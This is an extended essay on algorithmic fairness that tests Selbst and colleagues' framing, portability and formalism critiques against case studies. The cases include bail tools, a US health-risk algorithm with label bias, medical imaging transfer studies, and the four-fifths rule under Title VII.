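The critique's main example is bail. A risk assessment tool predicts missed court dates or new crimes, but the court decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. In most places the judge sees the score as a recommendation and may ignore it. Suppose the tool's makers guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit. If judges follow the tool only some of the time, they in effect move the thresholds, and the guarantee weakens. If they also overrule it more readily for one group, the guarantee may not hold at all.

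An invented example shows both effects. A tool rates 100 defendants in each of two groups as high, medium or low risk, and recommends detaining those rated high. Its makers guarantee that the groups' detention rates will differ by at most 5 percentage points. The tool rates 30 people as high risk and 10 as medium in group A, and 34 as high and 26 as medium in group B.

| What the judge does | Detained, group A | Detained, group B | Gap |
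|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 30 | 34 | 4 points |
| Also detains everyone rated medium | 40 | 60 | 20 points |
| Releases 10 of those rated high in A, and 2 in B | 20 | 32 | 12 points |

In the second row, the judge treats everyone with the same rating alike, but the gap still grows to five times its original size. In the third row, the judge is more lenient towards group A. An auditor who tested only the tool would find a gap of 4 points in all three cases.

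The guarantee holds for the recommendations, but not necessarily for the detentions. How much this matters depends on how much discretion people have, and a lender that approves loans automatically has no equivalent of the judge to model. Even then, an analysis limited to the data frame can miss a serious problem, because somebody had to decide what the model should predict.

### A health programme that predicted cost

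The best-known evidence comes from US health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses the scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

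The algorithm did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the coming year, a stand-in for the need for care. It predicted that label about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of calibration within groups would have shown little wrong. Among the 5% of patients it scored as riskiest, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059.

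The researchers then ran the same test against health instead of cost. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Both results can hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, which makes this a clear case of label bias. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including practical barriers to reaching a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

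To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who were automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real programme could not be expected to produce a change that large, because the simulation relied on how ill people turned out to be, which no hospital could know in advance.

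Black patients made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the people put forward, so by the standard of demographic parity the tool appeared to favour them already. Enforcing equal selection rates would have taken places away from Black patients, although they were sicker than white patients with the same score.

What worked was a different label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, still without race, and changed only the outcome to predict. For the 3% of patients whom each model rated riskiest, the results were:

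| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of this group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models differed much less in how well they found costly or sick people. Someone comparing the models only on predictive performance could easily have missed the effect on Black patients.

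The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined cost with health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The reduction describes the scores, and the study does not report whether patients became healthier.

Human oversight had done very little to correct the bias. Doctors could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the people who joined the programme were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 29.2% if the patients with the worst predicted health had been enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues say the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by their own test the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant.

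This case supports the critique because finding the fault required knowledge of how illness turns into medical bills. The fault lay in what the hospital wanted the label to stand for, so nobody could have found it by checking the model against that label. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list this mismatch between the recorded target and what people care about as a recurring flaw of systems that base decisions on predictions about individuals. But the case limits the critique too, because the repair was technical and easy. The company could keep its patients, features and training procedure, and nobody had to redesign the health system first. The repair also needed no debiasing algorithm, which fits Ceccon and colleagues' finding that bad labels do more harm than scarce data.

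### Can a model be unfair by itself?

It seems natural to say that the health algorithm was unfair and that the new label made it less so, but if fairness belongs only to whole social systems, both statements are category errors.

Deng and Varzi (2019), in *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness*, defend something close to the original claim. They call fairness a context-sensitive value and compare it to usefulness. A chair is more useful when it is the last free seat at a dinner table than when it stands in a bare room. Similarly, equal false positive rates may matter a lot in sentencing, where a false positive can keep someone in jail, and less in hiring, where the employer can dismiss an unsuitable recruit. Anyone who applies a fairness formula therefore needs to explain why equalizing that particular rate is morally required in that setting.

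However, the chair comparison supports a weaker conclusion than that calling a model fair is a category error. The room affects how useful the chair is, but usefulness is still a property of the chair. Fairness could likewise depend on the setting and still be a property of the model.

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that predictions themselves can be unjust. They propose that a model is "predictively just" only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They reason that tools for measuring and describing the world tend to work better for people who are already better off. Exam-monitoring software, for example, may work worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras use lighter skin as the default. Such failures result from past injustice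 and help perpetuate it, so developers have a reason to counter them whatever anyone later does with the predictions.

The wrong is worse when the poor performance has an unjust cause, and when a powerful organisation endorses the model. It is less serious when the cause is only a statistical artefact, such as the infra-marginality that Corbett-Davies and Goel describe. On this view, Hedden's coin predictor is not unjust, because neither room's occupants have suffered injustice and nothing depends on the result.

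Lazar and Stone accept that the justice of decisions and procedures matters more than the justice of predictions, but they give reasons for judging predictions separately. People often justify a decision by citing the prediction behind it, which is circular if the prediction can be judged only by the decisions it leads to. Developers who are held responsible for every social outcome may also start to adjust predictions to produce the society they prefer, without any democratic process. Lazar and Stone want developers to test a model over a range of reasonable thresholds and leave the choice of threshold to whoever has the authority to make it.

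Their account contradicts the second premise of Selbst and colleagues but keeps many of its practical implications. An engineer cannot apply the principle without knowing which groups a society disadvantages and why a model does worse for them. The principle also leaves open what counts as good performance. The health algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it violates the principle only if performance means predicting health. The principle is also only a necessary condition, so a model that meets it could still contribute to an unjust decision.

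In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that relying on algorithmic systems alone is procedurally unjust where society is structurally unjust. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that track crime patterns, burden some groups more than others and operate under structural injustice. It argues that no current theory, including predictive justice, fully explains why the two nevertheless seem morally different.

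A more modest defence of metrics treats them as diagnostic tests, in which a bad result is a reason to investigate and not a full measure of fairness. Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration in this way. When they found that the scores were not calibrated for health, they traced the problem to the label the model was trained to predict, instead of forcing the scores to be calibrated. The law professor Sandra Mayson (2019) similarly treats risk predictions themselves as diagnoses, which can call for support as well as restraint. She also distinguishes distorted records of an event from real differences in how often it happens, and a gap in a metric is not enough to tell the two apart.

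Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) asks whether fairness constraints can escape this problem. An earlier version, *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022), calls for researchers to evaluate fairness methods on more than the objective they optimise. Levelling down is one reason to do so. Using a metric as a diagnostic test involves no category error, because the analyst doesn't claim that passing it makes the model fair.

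### Modelling the people who use the tool

For the framing trap, Selbst and colleagues recommend "heterogeneous engineering", a term from the sociologist John Law. It means designing the technical parts of a system together with the people and institutions that make them work. To make calls, a mobile phone needs network companies, regulators and standards bodies as well as batteries and radio protocols. The designer of a risk assessment tool would likewise account for how people will act, without trying to control them, by considering social factors such as judges' incentives, the habits of a particular court and the rules that bind it.

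Law himself says this is difficult because the parts keep changing. Selbst and colleagues also concede that including everything would remove the benefits of abstraction. They suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social element and stating which parts a fairness guarantee covers.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023), in *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, do this mathematically for a person who follows a tool selectively. They call a tool "compliance-robustly fair" if no pattern of following and ignoring it can make the final decisions less fair than the person's decisions without it. Suppose a loan officer, working alone, approves 80% of good borrowers in group A and 60% in group B:

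| | Good borrowers approved, A | Good borrowers approved, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| First tool's recommendations | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Officer follows the first tool only for A | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Second tool's recommendations | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Officer follows the second tool only for A | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Both tools satisfy equal opportunity in isolation, but only the second is safe against selective use. Ge and colleagues prove that a tool is compliance-robust exactly when it meets three conditions:

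- The gap in its own recommendations is no larger than the person's gap.
- It is never less favourable than the person to any type of applicant in the worse-off group.
- It is never more favourable than the person to any type of applicant in the better-off group.

The last condition can prevent a tool from correcting a person's mistakes. The officer in the example wrongly refuses a fifth of the good borrowers in group A, and a compliance-robust tool cannot recommend approving them. If the officer's decisions had no gap between the groups, the only compliance-robust tool would repeat those decisions. Ge and colleagues also show that in some cases no tool can be compliance-robust, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the person alone. They conclude that an institution may do better with a tool that fails the usual fairness metric, which is a stronger result than the bail example requires.

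They tested the idea on criminal sentencing records from Virginia, where judges had used a risk assessment tool since 2002. They estimated how each of 170 judges would have decided alone and when each followed the tool, and then simulated other tools:

| Simulated tool | Judges whose decisions became less fair |
|---|---|
| Most accurate | 54% |
| Most accurate that satisfies equal opportunity | 14% |
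| Compliance-robust | 2 of 170, by a negligible amount |

In this simulation, the ordinary fairness constraint failed for about one judge in seven, although on average it improved both fairness and accuracy. The results depend on the assumption that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases as the old one. The guarantee for the compliance-robust tool does not require this assumption, but it does require a good estimate of how each judge decides without a tool.

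A person's prior beliefs can also reverse the effect of a common fairness measure, leaving the protected attribute out of a prediction. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) considers a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups. Suppose men and women both average 50 on a test, but an evaluator expects men to average 55 and women 45. A prediction that ignores gender gives an average of 50 for everyone, which matches the evaluator's overall expectation, so the evaluator can still believe in the 10-point gap. Separate averages of 50 for men and 50 for women would contradict that belief. In the model, leaving out the protected attribute can therefore increase the final disparity, even though it reduces disparity when the machine decides alone.

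In one experiment, people estimated test-takers' maths scores from their age, gender and education, with the help of an average score for similar people. Participants gave women lower estimates than men on average when that score combined both genders, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero when it was gender-specific. Women had actually scored higher than men, so the estimated gap was closer to the real one but still wrong. The researchers describe the results as preliminary. They attribute the error mainly to participants misunderstanding how education relates to scores for each gender, rather than to a lower opinion of women with similar profiles.

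Other work designs recommendations to suit the user's behaviour. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), the most effective recommendations were designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. People who received them made better decisions than either people alone or the best algorithm alone. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) adds that a tool that violates a fairness metric may still improve on what people did without it. An institution should therefore compare the whole decision process before and after adopting the tool, not just compare the tool with an ideal.

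These models address the warning about framing, but they do so with more abstraction. They also reveal a tension in the critique, because a judge and a risk score together are still only part of the criminal justice system, which is itself part of a larger society. If calling the score fair is a category error, calling the pair fair should be one too, and heterogeneous engineering could never produce a fairness guarantee. That remedy makes sense only if people can judge the fairness of a part once they state its boundary and their assumptions about everything outside it.

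Other methods also look beyond the model, without representing people as equations. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) treats fairness as a property of people and software together, and uses known causes of unfairness, such as over-reliance on recommendations, as prompts to search for hazards. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and concluded that purely technical and purely social approaches both fall short. One of their examples is a law against collecting data on gender or ethnicity, which also hinders most debiasing methods.

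## Moving a fairness method from one setting to another

Ge and colleagues' guarantee depends on estimates of how 170 Virginia judges decide, so a court in another state could not adopt it without making new estimates. Selbst and colleagues expect this whenever designers take social context seriously, because the more designers tailor a system to one court or employer, the less of it anyone can reuse elsewhere. They use the term "portability trap" for reusing a system without regard to the new setting.

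Programmers prize code that works anywhere, and fairness researchers have inherited this preference. They treat a definition of fairness as a module that can be added to any objective or dataset. Selbst and colleagues call the reductions method a "stand-out example" because it can be wrapped around almost any classifier. But each module relies on an assumption about the world that may hold in one setting and not in another.

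### Two assumptions about the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as reliability as a borrower, from the records that stand in for them. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so a designer has to assume something about them. The paper describes two common assumptions:

- **"What you see is what you get":** the records reflect the qualities that matter. For every pair of people, the difference between their records is within a small amount ε of the true difference between them.
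- **"We're all equal":** the groups are alike in the qualities that matter. The earthmover distance between them, measured on the true qualities, is below a small ε.

The earthmover distance between the groups' loan scores is 0.3. Under the first assumption, this reflects a real difference between the applicants, and under the second, it comes from how the records were made.

Suppose the bank's records label 60 people in group A and 30 in group B as good borrowers. The records may be accurate. But perhaps staff marked late payments as defaults in group B and overlooked them in group A, and 60 people in each group are really good borrowers. Suppose also that the scores still rank people correctly within each group. The bank can use one threshold, which gives 60 loans to group A and 25 to group B, or give 60 loans to each group. The results for group B are:

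| Rule | What is true | Good borrowers refused, B | Loans that default, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Records are accurate | 10 of 30 | 5 of 25 |
| One threshold | Groups are alike | 40 of 60 | 5 of 25 |
| Equal selection rates | Records are accurate | 0 of 30 | 30 of 60 |
| Equal selection rates | Groups are alike | 12 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

In every case, the bank refuses 12 of the 60 good borrowers in group A, and 12 of its 60 loans to that group default. Equal selection rates treat the two groups identically if the groups are alike, but if the records are accurate, half the loans to group B default under the same rule.

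Friedler and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that treating people with similar records similarly is fair if the records are accurate, while giving groups similar outcomes overall is nondiscriminatory if the groups are alike. Each rule fails under the other assumption. In their view, most early debiasing methods, including massaging and feature repair, assume that the groups are alike.

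The pairing is slightly oversimplified. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) points out that someone who trusts the records can also choose a group metric, such as calibration, that allows base rates to differ. Both assumptions can also be false, because biased records may exaggerate a real difference. An institution may also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy because it believes people should not suffer for circumstances they could not control. The mathematics is then the same, but half the loans to group B still default, and someone has to cover the losses.

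The right fairness method can depend on which label the model predicts, even within one court. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, although police arrest members of one group more often for the same crime. A correction towards equal predicted rates could suit a model trained on those arrests, but it might not suit one that predicts missed court dates, which courts record directly.

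### Why new data may not be enough

Domain adaptation and transfer learning are statistical methods for adjusting a model to data from a new setting. Selbst and colleagues grant that these methods provide some portability, but object that they represent a change of setting only as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels, meaning how often each combination occurs.

Suppose two towns have identical data on 200 loan applicants. In one, a refused applicant can try five other banks. In the other, there is only one bank, and a borrower who defaults loses the family home. Because the data are the same, no adaptation method would change the model, even though the towns have reason to worry about different errors. Selbst and colleagues note that concerns about fairness can differ this much even between neighbouring courts.

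"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" explains the problem with an idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had different electrical standards in mind and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people would meter and pay for electricity. Akrich called designers' expectations about how people will use a technology its "script". On this view, a debiasing method has a script too. Its designers assume certain labels, users and consequences of a decision, and the method may not produce fair outcomes where these are missing.

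Selbst and colleagues conclude that designing for portability will "almost always" undo the possibility of fairness. A story about generators can't show how often that happens, but several groups of researchers have measured what happens to fairness when a model is moved to a new setting.

### Models that were fair where they were trained

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a gap will stay the same. The gap in demographic parity does not change if the features have the same distribution within each group in both places, and the gap in equalized odds does not change if they have the same distribution among people with the same group and outcome. If the bank opens a branch where group B makes up a quarter of applicants instead of half, but each group has the same mix of scores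 and outcomes as before, every gap stays the same.

Now suppose group B is better off in the new town. Of its 100 applicants, 50 score 0.8, 25 score 0.4 and 25 score 0. The scores are still calibrated, and group A has not changed. With the original threshold of 0.6, the bank would lend to 80% of good borrowers in each group. But at home the bank had corrected its model for equal opportunity by also lending to 40% of the people in group B who score 0.4. If it uses that rule in the new town, it lends to 88% of good borrowers in group B and 80% in group A, so the correction creates a gap between the groups.

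Schrouff and colleagues found that a fairness method that narrowed the accuracy gap between age groups in one part of a Boston hospital widened it in another. They trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, and then used it in the cardiac units. Before post-processing, the largest gap was about 7 percentage points in both types of unit. Post-processing for equalized odds cut it to 0.8 points in the general units but raised it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units. The violation of equalized odds in the cardiac units also rose, from 0.05 to 0.16.

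Their other model identified skin conditions from photographs. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on patients from two US states, and by 12.86 points on patients from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more common among them, and the images differed too. Schrouff and colleagues observe that existing methods with guarantees mostly handle one such change at a time.

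The largest test used chest X-rays. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on images from Boston, with and without debiasing, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that predicted well in Boston generally predicted well elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. In five of 16 pairings of a diagnosis with a protected attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three, they tended to be fairer elsewhere, but only weakly. In the other eight, this positive correlation was stronger, and for one diagnosis paired with age it was almost perfect.

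These results do not support "almost always", but they do mean that a small gap at the original site is a poor guide to the gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal features contained the least information about patients' age, race or sex had smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than models chosen for their small gap in Boston. Adversarial training to remove that information gave the best average result at new sites of the methods they compared.

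A change of place seems to affect a model's fairness more than the passing of a few years. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census surveys to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They corrected models in one state so that racial groups received positive predictions at equal rates (demographic parity), then tested them in the other 49. The gap between groups often returned, and accuracy could rise or fall. When they trained national models on data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018, accuracy fell slightly and the gap hardly changed, with or without debiasing, though four fairly calm years are a mild test. A model's bias can also change between development and use in a single city. Amsterdam debiased a welfare model, but the bias reversed when the model was put into use.

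### Moving the method and retraining the model

An institution can avoid some of these failures by taking only the algorithm and fitting it to local data. Ding and colleagues compared one national model with separate models for each state, and measured the national gap in selection rates between white and Black people:

| Method | Accuracy, national model | Gap, national model | Accuracy, state models | Gap, state models |
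|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| Learned fair representations | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Post-processing for parity | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Local fitting helped, although the ordinary model gained as much accuracy from it as the debiased ones. The methods still worked better in some states than in others. Learned fair representations cut the gap by about 10 percentage points in some states and by almost nothing in others. Post-processing lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

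A small change in the prediction task can change how a fairness method performs. The $50,000 cut-off in the Adult data was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other cut-offs, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. With the reductions method set to enforce demographic parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as they raised the cut-off.

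*Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) helps explain why a remedy can work in one setting and fail in another. In simulations with two groups, one of them scarce in the training data, giving the scarce group more weight or more records improved predictions for it when the features predicted the outcome differently in each group. When the relationship was the same in both groups, these remedies only added noise. Rebalancing data therefore relies on an assumption about how the groups differ. In both the simulations and hospital records of heart failure patients, the effects also depended on the type of model and on how closely the new site resembled the old one.

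Using data from 12 US hospitals, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, added data on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital to data on 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for white and Black patients but lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other". Neither the number of patients added from a group nor the similarity between the two hospitals' patients predicted which groups would benefit. Some of this unpredictability is probably noise, since the tests used 400 patients per hospital and some groups were small. Combining added data with recalibration worked best.

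A fix based on the cause of a performance gap may transfer better to a new setting than a generic one. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) studied models that outline the heart in MRI scans. The researchers had traced most of the difference between ethnic groups to parts of the image outside the heart, so they gave the model cropped images. On scans from an outside source, cropping improved results for both groups, while oversampling the smaller group did not help. But the original model showed no significant bias on those scans, so they were a weak test of whether either fix removes bias.

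### When the relevant groups change

All these studies measure the same groups in both places, which is not always possible. Of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only the two from the United States recorded patients' race. The Spanish and Vietnamese collections recorded age and sex but not race, so nobody could check whether racial fairness in Boston carried over to Alicante or Hanoi, or whether American racial categories were the right ones to check there.

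Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues examine the problem of moving fairness methods to India in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), which draws on 36 interviews. Caste and religion are central to disadvantage there, and methods built around American racial categories leave them out. The data are also a less reliable record of individuals, because many people have no internet access and family members often share a phone, so one device's history may describe several people. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that adapting a model's fairness metrics to India may be "window dressing" if the affected communities have no influence over the system. Interviews can identify groups and information missing from a dataset, though they cannot measure how often models fail.

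Disability is a difficult case even within one country. Shari Trewin argues in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) that disabilities are extremely diverse and that people often keep them private because they fear discrimination. A single disability category can therefore hide a serious failure. Suppose 100 disabled people apply for a job, five of them blind, and a screening test fails every blind applicant but passes half of all the others, disabled or not. The pass rate for disabled applicants is 47.5%, which is 2.5 points below the rate for non-disabled applicants and well within the four-fifths rule. Measuring blind applicants separately could reveal the failure, but five people are too few for a reliable rate, and some of them may not have told the employer they are blind.

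### Whether toolkits and documentation meet the objection

One reply to the critique is that an algorithm can be moved to a new setting even if the label "fair" does not carry over. The reductions method keeps a chosen gap below a chosen limit on its training data, whether those data describe loans or parole. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) goes further, arguing that debiasing techniques can move between fields when the problems are statistically equivalent. On its benchmarks, accuracy for the worst-off group differed by less than 3% between problems that are equivalent under its theory.

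This reply seems right about algorithms, and Selbst and colleagues allow for it. They advise researchers to assume that an off-the-shelf method may need changes, and they object to calling code "fair" because doing so encourages others to adopt it without learning its assumptions. But two settings can be statistically equivalent and still differ in whether the labels are sound or which gap matters, as in the two towns with identical tables. Someone still has to judge both in each setting, and toolkits differ in how much they help.

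The AIF360 toolkit offers the most methods. According to Delaney and colleagues, who built the rival OxonFair, most of these methods do not let the user choose the fairness metric, and the toolkit supports only two groups. A user who picks a method for convenience may therefore adopt its assumption about the world without noticing. OxonFair offers one adjustable method and lets policymakers and people who know the field choose the metric. Because it can set thresholds on new data, a hospital could use it to tune a purchased model on its own patients' data. But with 20 possible thresholds per group, its search covers 3.2 million combinations for five groups and about 10 trillion for ten, so it is poorly suited to treating the many forms of disability as separate groups.

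Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the toolkit's user guide, deals with the objection most directly. It avoids the word "debiasing" and advises users to start from the harm a system might do and who is at risk. Users can define groups by any characteristic, such as whether someone is a native speaker of a language. The guide illustrates the portability trap with software that screens applicants for nursing jobs. An employer should not simply reuse that software for information technology jobs, because the skills and the balance of women and men differ. The guide also says that sometimes no metric is suitable. This is good advice, but users can run the code without reading it.

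Documentation can supply some of the missing information. Selbst and colleagues want researchers to write out their scripts, meaning the intended uses and limits of their code, and cite model cards as one way to do this. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and reports its intended uses and its test results for different groups. A card for the skin model could have accurately reported an age gap of 1.05 percentage points among US patients. A Colombian clinic would have learned from it that nobody had tested the model on patients like its own, but would still have needed local cases to discover the gap of 12.86 points.

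The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* likewise holds that an improvement on a developer's own test data may not persist at another institution. Few rules require anyone to check whether it does. Yang and colleagues report that, as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require tests of medical AI on outside data and relied on the developer's own assessment. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting some data from the intended site early, while the developers can still change the model, and monitoring fairness there after deployment.

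## What a mathematical definition of fairness leaves out

A hospital or court that fits a fairness method to its own data still has to decide which gap between groups to close. Selbst and colleagues argue that a formula cannot determine that choice and, separately, that formulas may not capture what people mean by fairness at all. They call reliance on formulas the formalism trap.

Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice between conflicting definitions of fairness has to depend on the social setting, because mathematics cannot settle it. An imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all the main metrics when base rates differ, and the proofs don't show which metric to give up. When software screens résumés, a wrongly accepted candidate makes a little extra work for the employer, because an interview follows, while a wrongly rejected candidate is no longer considered. That is a reason to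 compare true positive rates. (Selbst and colleagues write that an employer might worry less about false negatives than false positives, but their reasons support the opposite.) In criminal justice, they would compare false positive rates instead.

Hardly anyone disputes that mathematics alone can't settle which fairness metric to use, and researchers on educational testing had reached much the same view by the late 1970s. Mathematics can still narrow the choice by showing which metrics conflict and how many extra errors each one causes.

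The other, more radical claim is that there may be no formula that validly describes fairness. Selbst and colleagues say that fairness can be procedural, contextual and politically contestable, and that these properties are central to the concept. If so, a definition that leaves them out describes something other than fairness, rather than describing fairness imperfectly.

### Reasons and settings

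Suppose two firms each employ 100 women and 100 men, and each dismisses five women and five men. The first firm dismissed all ten for poor work. In the second, a manager dismissed one of the women because she was a woman. Only the second firm broke the law, but every group metric gives both firms the same result. Selbst and colleagues conclude that the law mainly concerns how a decision was made, while the metrics measure outcomes.

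This is a good objection to group metrics but a weaker one to formulas in general. US employment law forbids treating someone worse "because of" their sex, and courts often interpret such wording by asking whether the decision would have been different if the person had been of a different sex. Counterfactual fairness is a mathematical version of a similar test. But applying it requires knowing how the manager decided, which a table of outcomes doesn't show. Some researchers do consider procedure. All 45 software engineering reviews examined in *Fairness Across Fields* define fairness by the distribution of results, but 19 also consider how people make the decisions.

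Context matters because people distinguish between others all the time, and only some distinctions are wrong. Selbst and colleagues take this point from the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman and add that the law differs by attribute, by sphere of life and by who is discriminating. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, contains examples. An employer may require a particular sex, religion or national origin when the job genuinely needs it, but never a particular race. A law that unintentionally burdens one race more than another does not violate the Constitution, yet an employer's test with the same effect may violate the Civil Rights Act.

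*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should sometimes treat groups differently. Many fairness tests for these models count any such difference as bias. The US military draft, however, applies to men and not to women, so a model that says the same about both is wrong. The harm a remark does can also depend on which group it is about. For example, calling Muslims terrorists may do more harm than calling girls terrorists.

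The researchers wrote about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Only some of the questions call for distinguishing between groups. They measured how often a model distinguished between groups when it should, and how often the distinctions it made were correct. A model that always treated groups identically would get a perfect score on a test of identical treatment but fail the first measure. Across ten models, doing well on existing fairness tests did not guarantee doing well on these measures, and existing debiasing methods could make models worse at distinguishing between groups when they should.

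This is good evidence that identical treatment is the wrong standard for some questions. It is less clearly evidence against formal definitions, since the new test also produces numbers. But the test depends on people deciding the right answer to each question beforehand. That is fairly easy for questions about the military draft but harder for questions about degrees of harm, because people disagree about them.

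Selbst and colleagues use "contestability" to refer to disagreement about what is fair. Court cases and legislation change what counts as discrimination, and campaigns change what people think is fair. A programmer who writes a single definition into code takes a side in that disagreement, and Selbst and colleagues consider this undemocratic when the process is not transparent.

### The four-fifths rule in a legal case

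US discrimination law considers more than numerical disparities. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, could forbid such requirements even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

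In 1978, federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose the 200 people in the loan example are applying for jobs, and the model selects 60 from group A and 25 from group B. The ratio is 25/60, or 42%, so the employer fails the guideline. It would need to select 48 people from group B to pass.

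Under the Guidelines, even this first test depends on sample size and statistical significance as well as the ratio. If five people from each group apply and the employer hires three from one and two from the other, the ratio is 67%, but one different decision would reverse the result. If 10,000 people from each group apply and the selection rates are 60% and 50%, the ratio is 83%, which passes, even though chance would almost never produce such a gap.

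A low ratio does not settle a case. Under the statute as Congress amended it in 1991, a disparate impact claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice, here the model, causes the disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

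The employer in the example could therefore fail the four-fifths rule and still win the case, if the model identified good workers and nobody could offer a suitable alternative. But suppose better data would let the employer build a model that selects 60 people from group A, 54 of them good workers, and 30 from group B, 27 of them good workers. The ratio would rise only to 50%, which still fails the guideline, but the new model would make 18 errors instead of 39. If it cost no more, an employer that refused to use it could lose the case. Under the doctrine, a court compares the employer's practice with the available alternatives, and the ratio alone doesn't include that comparison.

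### Whether debiasing is itself unlawful

The employer could also reach 48 selections by setting a lower threshold for group B. If the groups are races or sexes, this is probably illegal. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. A model that scores applicants seems close enough to a test for the ban to apply. Similarly, a federal rule called Regulation B generally forbids lenders to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction.

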